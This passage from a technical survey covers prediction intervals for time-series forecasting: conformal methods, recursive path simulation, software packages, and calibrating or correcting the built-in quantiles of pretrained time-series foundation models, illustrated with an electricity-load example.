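All the COVID-19 series came from the same five months, with different regions for calibration and testing. A national surge would affect both groups, whereas a real forecaster has to calibrate on an earlier period. For a load forecaster, the results support optimised shapes over the other joint methods but give little evidence of how any of them would handle drift.

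### The 2026 AutoARIMA benchmark

In January 2026, Sabashvili compared eight methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. The forecasts reached 12 months ahead, and the target coverage was 90%. Horizon-specific split conformal prediction met the target and had the best Winkler scores. The forecasting model's own intervals came second and ACI third.

AcMCP and a version of CF-RNN also met the target but had significantly worse scores than the leading three. CF-RNN was at a disadvantage because Sabashvili measured its coverage jointly. Covering the whole year requires a target of 99.2% for each month, which widens the intervals, and a Winkler score for 90% monthly intervals penalises the extra width.

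EnbPI, SPCI and the statsforecast library's built-in conformal method all covered less than 90% of outcomes, and SPCI covered the least. The library's low coverage may come from its default setting, which the benchmark kept, of using only two past errors per horizon. Manokhin tested this on daily births, river flow and hourly electricity demand, keeping the point forecasts the same. The library's 90% intervals covered 61% to 66% of outcomes with two errors per horizon and 79% to 82% with ten. Horizon-specific split conformal prediction covered about 91% when it used all the errors known at the time.

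The benchmark's forecaster was AutoARIMA, a classical model that chooses its own form for each series. Conformal methods use only the forecast errors, so the advice to calibrate each horizon separately should also apply to deep models. The ranking of the methods may change, because a large network can have quite different errors on new data, and one network that serves thousands of series can forecast many of them badly at once. The runner-up can't be used with a network that returns only point forecasts, because it took its intervals from ARIMA's own error formula. In Huang and Qiu's tests on deep forecasters, PID was more reliable than conformal prediction without updates.

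### Forecasters that use their own outputs

Some models predict all 24 hours in one pass. Recursive, or autoregressive, models predict one hour, add that prediction to the input window as if it were an observation, and then predict the next hour.

In the load example, each one-hour prediction has an error of 12.5 MW. If a user applied the one-hour interval of ±21 MW to every step, it would cover only about 68% of outcomes a day ahead.

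Repeated point forecasts can also be biased. Suppose demand for cooling adds 20 MW for every degree above 25°C, and the temperature is equally likely to be 22°C or 26°C. The average extra load is 10 MW, but a model that receives only the mean temperature of 24°C predicts no extra load.

Sampled paths carry the uncertainty forward:

1. Predict the next hour.
2. Draw a random error from the held-out one-hour residuals and add it to the prediction.
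3. Put the result into the input window and continue to the end of the horizon.
4. Generate a few hundred paths in this way, then take the 5% and 95% quantiles at each hour.

If v is the variance of the paths at each step, the load example gives

$$v_h=0.8^2\,v_{h-1}+12.5^2,\qquad v_0=0$$

The standard deviation rises, as it should, from 12.5 MW at the first hour to 16.0 MW at the second and 20.8 MW at the last. Two hundred paths of 24 hours require 4,800 predictions, but the paths can run as one batch, so the user waits for only 24 passes.

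To represent model uncertainty, each forecast path should use the same ensemble member or dropout mask from start to finish, because errors in the model's weights persist throughout the day. Switching members or masks every hour would let errors cancel out when they should accumulate.

Users can also use paths to estimate the uncertainty in a day's total energy, which hourly intervals alone don't determine. If each hour's error has a standard deviation of 20.9 MW, the standard deviation of the error in the day's total is about 102 MWh when the hourly errors are independent and 502 MWh when they are perfectly correlated. For a forecaster that returns all hours at once, the user can build paths by adding the complete 24-hour error sequence of a randomly chosen past day to the new forecast, which preserves the correlation between hours.

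Simulating paths by drawing a fresh error each hour assumes that one-hour errors are independent. The network may also behave differently on its own outputs than on real data, and pretrained models that forecast step by step can be overconfident. It is safer to run the full recursion on past dates and calibrate each horizon on the resulting errors, since these include everything that accumulates over the steps.

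The calibration can also become outdated within a single forecast. Sun and Yu trained a network to predict seven days of COVID-19 cases, then fed its predictions back in as input to extend the forecast to 14 days. Coverage was 88.2% when they reused the copula from the first week and 90.1% when they estimated a new one for the second.

### Software

Most packages need only past forecasts and outcomes, or a function that produces them, so they work with a frozen network.

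| Software | Methods | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| conformalForecast (R) | Split, weighted, ACI, PID and AcMCP for each horizon | A function that returns point forecasts, including stored ones from another system |
| pyconformal (Python) | Split and AcMCP for each horizon; ACI, DtACI, AgACI, PID, EnbPI and SPCI | Stored forecasts and outcomes, or a model it can fit and run; EnbPI needs retrained copies |
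| statsforecast and mlforecast (Python) | Split for each horizon | One of the library's own models |
| sktime (Python) | Empirical and conformal intervals | A forecaster with the library's interface |
| MAPIE (Python) | EnbPI and ACI | A regression model that it can call at every step |
| Code from Sun and Yu, and from Pang and Margellos | Joint regions | Error sequences from many separate series |

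Manokhin, who wrote pyconformal, found problems in several competing packages. MAPIE keeps ACI's working error rate between 0 and 1, which breaks the method's long-run guarantee. With a 10% target, MAPIE's intervals missed between 13.7% and 33.4% of outcomes on three drifting sequences, above the theoretical limit of 10.6%. The miss rate was normal on independent data, so a simple test wouldn't reveal the fault.

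By default, conformalForecast sets AcMCP's error-integration term using the largest error in the whole record, which in a backtest includes errors that have not yet occurred. Users can avoid this leak by setting the value themselves from earlier data. Speed may also matter for large backtests, since AcMCP took 107 seconds in conformalForecast and 2.5 seconds in pyconformal with 1,000 time steps and six horizons.

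## Pretrained time-series foundation models

The user of a foundation model gets a frozen forecaster that someone else trained, often on data the user never sees. Most of the recent models already return quantiles. The user has to decide whether to keep those quantiles, correct them, or discard them and build new intervals around the point forecasts.

### Current models and their outputs

*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) presents four models from Mistral. The largest ranked first among the models compared on three public benchmarks. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) announced Google's newest forecaster at the end of August. The licence in Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* limits its weights to non-commercial use. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes two more models, released with open weights in September.

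| Model | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral | 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99% | Public |
| TimesFM-3 | Quantiles | Public, non-commercial |
| t0-alpha and t0-beta | Quantiles | Public |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | Public |
| Moirai 2.0 | Quantiles | Public |
| TiRex | Quantiles | Public |
| Toto (first version) | Mixture of Student-t distributions | Public |
| Sundial | Sampled paths | Public |
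| Lag-Llama | Student-t distribution | Public |
| TimeGPT | Quantiles, intervals and simulated paths | Not public, paid service |

The type of probabilistic output can change between versions of a model. The first Moirai predicted a mixture of distributions, and Toto-2.0 has switched to quantiles. Users should also check which quantile levels a model offers. Several return only the deciles from 10% to 90%, so the widest interval they give directly is an 80% interval. Timestral's levels include 5% and 95%, which give a 90% interval.

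Petralia and colleagues explain what such quantiles should represent. If f is the unknown process that generates a series, the ideal forecast averages over all the processes that could have produced its history:

$$p(y_{\text{future}}\mid y_{\text{past}})=\int p(y_{\text{future}}\mid y_{\text{past}},f)\;p(f\mid y_{\text{past}})\,df$$

The first factor accounts for noise, and the second accounts for uncertainty about which process generated the series, so good quantiles include both. The training data determine which processes the model treats as plausible. If the training series contain too much unpredictable variation, the model's intervals will be too wide even for a regular series, and if they contain too little, the intervals will be too narrow.

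### Calibration of the built-in quantiles

Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models that return quantiles (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) against two baselines, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. The six datasets covered hourly product reviews, daily shopping, glucose, heart rate, daily crime and monthly patents. Calibration error was measured as the average gap between a quantile's level and the share of outcomes below it. For the foundation models, this error was near or below 5 percentage points on every dataset except patents, where all the models were badly calibrated and their intervals were too narrow. On the other five datasets, the foundation models' intervals were not consistently too wide or too narrow, while both baselines' intervals were usually too wide.

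Adler and colleagues suggest that training directly on a quantile loss helps the models avoid the overconfidence common in image and language networks. That can't be the whole explanation, since a flexible network can lower its quantile loss while its calibration gets worse. The size and variety of the training data probably help too.

They also compared output layers by keeping each model's earlier layers and training new final layers that returned quantiles, a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution or a mixture. All were about equally well calibrated except the normal distribution, whose intervals were consistently too wide. Rare large errors can cause this. Suppose the load forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 15 MW in 95% of hours and 60 MW in the rest. A normal distribution with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 19.8 MW, and its 80% interval of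 ± 25 MW covers 88% of outcomes.

Long forecasts were less reliable. A model that predicts 64 steps per pass has to use its own forecasts as input to reach 256 steps. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt feed back only a mean or median, which discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. Moirai 2.0 continues separately from each quantile, and Toto continues from random samples. All the models that Adler and colleagues ran on their own forecasts were overconfident at long range, especially when each pass covered few steps. With passes of 16 or 32 steps, continuing from each quantile often produced intervals whose coverage was at least 15 percentage points below the stated level. Random samples worked better but took more computation. TiRex and YingLong, which can predict the whole horizon without reusing their forecasts, tended to be better calibrated.

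Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found an even sharper decline on recently collected second-by-second traffic counts from a Romanian road junction. At a horizon of 1,800 seconds, TimesFM's 80% intervals covered about 7% of outcomes and Moirai's about 24%, while TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within 6 percentage points of the 80% target. The data allow only two test windows at that horizon, so the exact figures are unreliable, but errors this large are hard to attribute to chance.

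Their hourly record of Polish electricity is closer to the load example. TiRex's coverage missed the target by 1 to 4 percentage points in every setting. Chronos-2's gap fell from 17 to 4 points as its input grew from 120 to 624 hours, so about a month of history is a safer starting point than five days. Sundial missed the target by about 45 points at every input length.

### Undercoverage in volatile periods

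Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, show that intervals can have good coverage on average but poor coverage in some periods. They ran Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on bike rentals, electricity demand, air pollution and river flow, up to 16 steps ahead. On bike rentals up to four steps ahead, the three models' 80% intervals covered between 78% and 80% of outcomes overall, but coverage fell below 60% within some runs of 100 consecutive forecasts. Forecast errors were largest in summer, when demand peaked, and the intervals did not widen enough to match.

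They compared several repairs. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. Their own method, VCPI, instead forecasts the size of the next error with GARCH, a volatility model from econometrics:

1. Summarise the model's quantiles as one standard deviation σ̂ for each forecast.
2. Divide each past residual by its σ̂ to get a standardised error e.
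3. Fit the GARCH model to these errors, which gives a correction factor s for the next forecast.
4. Multiply σ̂ by s and by the quantiles of the remaining standardised errors, then add the results to the point forecast.

In its simplest form, the volatility model is

$$s_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2$$

where ω, a and b are fitted constants. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 for the load forecaster, and s is currently 1. Its 80% interval is ± 27 MW. An error of 1.3 standard deviations, which only just misses the interval, raises s to 1.05 and widens the next interval to ± 28 MW. An error of three standard deviations raises s to 1.48 and widens it to ± 40 MW. ACI would respond identically to both misses.

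The table gives results for electricity demand in New York State, one to four steps ahead. The local error is the typical gap between 80% and the coverage in each run of 100 forecasts. Perfect intervals with independent misses would still have a local error of about 0.04, because 100 forecasts are a small sample.

| Model | Intervals | Coverage | Local error | Width relative to built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
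| Chronos | Built-in | 76.2% | 0.080 | 1.00 |
| Chronos | ACI | 79.5% | 0.154 | 1.36 |
| Chronos | VCPI | 80.0% | 0.057 | 1.11 |
| Moirai 2 | Built-in | 77.9% | 0.082 | 1.00 |
| Moirai 2 | ACI | 80.2% | 0.151 | 1.28 |
| Moirai 2 | VCPI | 79.9% | 0.052 | 1.05 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Built-in | 72.1% | 0.103 | 1.00 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | ACI | 78.9% | 0.161 | 1.50 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | VCPI | 79.1% | 0.048 | 1.19 |

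ACI corrected average coverage, but its local coverage was worse than that of the built-in quantiles. This is probably because this version of ACI used plain residuals, which ignore changes in the models' predicted spread, while VCPI took those changes into account. A fairer comparison would apply ACI to residuals divided by the predicted spread.

VCPI has no coverage guarantee, and on bike rentals its intervals were too wide, covering 82% to 85% of outcomes. It also helps less at long horizons, because volatility forecasts return to their average. In the load example, the factor of 1.48 for the next hour falls to 1.17 for a forecast 24 hours ahead. Cho and Matteson report that the correction weakens beyond four to eight steps. On river flow, ACI became competitive at the longer horizons for 95% intervals. Volatility correction can also be combined with conformal prediction by dividing past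 residuals by the volatility-corrected spread and taking a conformal quantile of the results.

### Using nearly all the history for calibration

Split conformal prediction normally divides the local data between training and calibration. A pretrained model needs no local training, only enough recent history to fill its input window, so nearly all the remaining data can be used for calibration.

*Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher et al., 2025) measured the benefit on an hourly series from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Of the 8,760 hours in a year, the foundation models used 512 as context and 8,248 for calibration. An ensemble of statistical models with the usual 80% training share would have had 1,752 left for calibration. If the errors were as strongly autocorrelated as assumed earlier, chance variation in the calibration set would make coverage vary with a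 standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for the larger set and 2 for the smaller.

The advantage was clearest with only 93 days of data. For forecasts one day ahead, Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals covered 91.3% of outcomes and were less than a third as wide as those around a naive forecast. Its average error was 0.36 times the naive forecast's. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, had an average error 0.84 times the naive forecast's when trained on half the data and 1.20 times when trained on a fifth.

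A large calibration set did not guarantee coverage. Even when calibrated on the full year, Chronos-Bolt and two versions of TimesFM fell short of 90% coverage at three and seven days ahead. Achour and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exchangeability, since a year of scores mixes seasons. They also used one interval width for the whole forecast instead of calibrating each horizon separately.

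Forecasting takes little computation. The largest Timestral model takes 113 milliseconds on eight processor threads to forecast 96 steps from 2,048 past values, so forecasting from every hour of a past year takes about 17 minutes.

### Calibration data that the model has already seen

Calibrating on old data is risky if the foundation model was trained on the same series. Its residuals on those dates may be too small, as training residuals are for any other network. Suppose the load residuals have a standard deviation of 16 MW on dates the model has seen and 20.9 MW on new ones. Calibrating on the old dates gives a 90% interval of ±26 MW, which covers only 79% of new outcomes. Testing the interval on other dates the model has seen would not reveal the problem.

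This kind of overlap is common in public data. Adler and colleagues note that Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had trained on the shopping data used in their comparison. *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models via Multi-Patch Token Alignment* (2026) had to remove the overlap between LOTSA, a large training collection, and the GIFT-Eval benchmark before retraining its model. A private load record is safer, but the model may have trained on a neighbouring grid's load for the same dates, with the same heatwaves and holidays.

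The developer's list of training data is a good place to start checking for overlap with the user's data. Google Research's list for TimesFM-3, for example, includes Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. Mistral pretrained Timestral on synthetic series but then trained it further on a mix that included real ones, so overlap is still possible.

If the list is incomplete, the user can compare residuals from before and after the model's release. Larger residuals afterwards may mean that the model was trained on the earlier data, or only that the later period is harder to forecast. Running a simple seasonal forecast on both periods helps separate these explanations. If its error stays at 40 MW while the foundation model's rises from 16 to 20.9 MW, training on the earlier data is a plausible cause. A model trained entirely on synthetic series, such as TempoPFN, is a stronger control because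 its training data can't include either period.

The safest remedy is to calibrate and test only on outcomes from after the model's release. For TimesFM-3, this left about 2,300 hours of data by early December 2026, which is enough for a first calibration but includes no summer.

### RareCP: retrieving similar past errors

Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, keep only a model's point forecasts and build intervals from errors made in similar conditions. The method adds a small trained network around the frozen forecaster:

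1. Store the input window and signed residual of every calibration case.
2. For a new forecast, use the network to convert the new window and the stored ones into lists of numbers, and measure how similar they are.
3. Retrieve the k most similar cases and give the closest ones the most weight. Several "experts" do this in parallel, each with its own measure of similarity.
4. Mix the experts' weighted residuals into one distribution and add its lower and upper quantiles to the forecast.
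5. Adjust the working error rate with ACI as outcomes arrive.

Suppose the retrieved load residuals are −30, −10, 5, 20 and 40 MW, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted 10% and 90% quantiles are −30 and 20 MW. Adding these to a forecast of 500 MW gives an 80% interval from 470 to 520 MW, which is asymmetric around the forecast because the residuals are asymmetric around zero.

The choice of k involves a trade-off. Apart from constants and a term for dependence over time, Heurich and colleagues show that the error in the estimated distribution is of the order

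$$K^{-1/2}+\Big(\frac{K}{n}\Big)^{\beta/d}$$

where K is the number of cases retrieved from n, d is the number of dimensions in which cases can differ, and β measures how smoothly the error distribution changes between similar cases. With n = 10,000, β = 1 and d = 2, retrieving 100 cases gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Retrieving either 10 or 1,000 gives about 0.35. Too few cases make the quantiles noisy, and too many bring in errors from different conditions.

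Training leaves out one calibration case at a time, builds an interval for it from other cases, and adjusts the network to reduce a smoothed Winkler score. The same calibration set then supplies the residuals for the first intervals. Heurich and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse breaks the separation their theory assumes, but they prefer it because splitting a small set leaves too little data for learning. The reuse also weakens one of their arguments for choosing conformal prediction over built-in quantiles, which is that conformal prediction has a finite-sample guarantee.

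The RareCP evaluation used a core group of ten GIFT-Eval datasets and a full group of 22 that includes those ten. The series ranged from five-minute to weekly data, and each input window contained 64 steps. Settings were tuned on earlier data from the core group and reused unchanged on the full group. Every conformal method received identical point forecasts. The table gives Winkler scores for 80% intervals, divided by each series' standard deviation. Lower scores are better. ResCP, like RareCP, weights past residuals by similarity.

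| Datasets | Forecaster | Equal weights | ACI | ResCP | RareCP | Built-in quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 10 | TiRex | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Core 10 | TimesFM-2.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Core 10 | TabPFN-TS | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Core 10 | ARIMA | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.68 | Not tested |
| All 22 | TiRex | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
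| All 22 | TimesFM-2.5 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| All 22 | TabPFN-TS | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| All 22 | ARIMA | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 1.10 | Not tested |

RareCP scored best among the conformal methods in seven of the eight comparisons. It beat the built-in quantiles in two of three comparisons on the core datasets but lost all three on the full group of 22, where the built-in quantiles' scores were 12% to 24% lower. Its coverage also fell, from about 80% on the core datasets to between 72% and 75% on the full group. With TiRex, these averages imply about 71% coverage on the 12 datasets not used for tuning. Results on a new kind of series are likely to be closer to those on these 12, which is a reason to tune the method on local data.

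More than half of RareCP's improvement over equal weights came from learning which past cases are similar, and about a fifth came from limiting retrieval to the closest cases. Going from one expert to three lowered the score from 0.620 to 0.611. Using 30 lowered it only to 0.607 and took over four times as long as using one, so a simple version may be enough.

All these tests forecast a single step ahead, and nobody has yet shown that the retrieval works as well a day ahead. The errors of a day-ahead load forecast are known only a day later, and the conditions that make the next hour hard to predict may no longer hold by tomorrow evening. The experiment also tests only keeping or replacing the built-in quantiles, not correcting them.

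### Extreme quantiles in a value-at-risk study

In *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?*, Jheng, Tak and colleagues (2026) corrected the models' own forecasts of value at risk, a loss threshold that a bank expects to exceed with a small probability, here 1% a day. Errors at this level are costly. The forecasts covered five Central and Eastern European stock indices and five exchange rates between 2018 and 2025.

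For Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, they used nine deciles. The lowest is the 10% quantile, far from the 1% quantile they needed, so they fitted a Student-t distribution to the deciles and read the threshold from its tail. The threshold therefore depends on the shape of that distribution as well as on the model. They describe Moirai 2.0 as returning samples from a mixture, but Adler and colleagues treat it as a quantile model, as do Cho and Matteson. The conformal correction then shifted each threshold by the 1% quantile of the differences between returns and thresholds over the previous 250 days.

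Banking rules put a model in a "green zone" if losses exceed the threshold on at most four of 250 days. Jheng and colleagues report that uncorrected Chronos-2 had a green-zone rate of 90%, the same as a standard volatility model, and that correction raised Chronos-2's rate to 96.7%. They conclude that the correction brings significant improvements.

Their own miss rates support this less clearly. Averaged over the ten series, Chronos-2 exceeded the 1% threshold on 1.09% of days before correction and 1.58% after it. TimesFM's rate rose from 1.43% to 1.65%, and only Moirai's improved, from 1.53% to 1.44%. The correction did make TimesFM's and Moirai's miss rates more even across series. Moirai's worst rate, for the Romanian leu, fell from 4.0% to 1.3%.

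Two details help to explain the figures. An ordinary 1% quantile of 250 scores is about the third smallest score, and new cases fall below that 1.2% of the time even if the data are exchangeable. Using the second smallest guarantees a rate of at most 1%. The corrected Chronos-2 rates are all fractions of roughly 150 to 170 forecasts, which suggests that the test was much shorter than the 2,000 days in the period. At that length, a correct model would have one or two misses per series, so the green-zone rate is weak evidence. Over 250 days, a perfectly calibrated model with independent misses would stay in the green zone only 89% of the time.

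### Keeping, correcting or replacing the quantiles

The model's built-in quantiles are worth keeping if they include the levels the user needs and have good coverage on outcomes from after the model's release, at each horizon and in volatile periods. These conditions are most likely to hold for short horizons and for models that predict the whole horizon without using their own forecasts as inputs. The results on the 22 GIFT-Eval datasets are a good reason not to discard built-in quantiles by default.

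Correction is better when the intervals widen at the right times but have the wrong coverage, or when the model lacks the required level. Conformalised quantile regression can turn the 10% and 90% quantiles into a 90% interval by moving both outwards. For volatile series and horizons of a few steps, a volatility factor should come first. At levels such as 1%, a few hundred scores are too few for a precise correction.

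The quantiles are worth replacing if their spread has little relation to the size of the errors, or if they collapse at long horizons, as TimesFM's did on the traffic data. The simplest substitute is a conformal interval around the point forecast, calibrated separately for each horizon. This is also the natural choice for a service that returns only point forecasts. RareCP is worth trying for one-step forecasts with a long record in which similar conditions recur.
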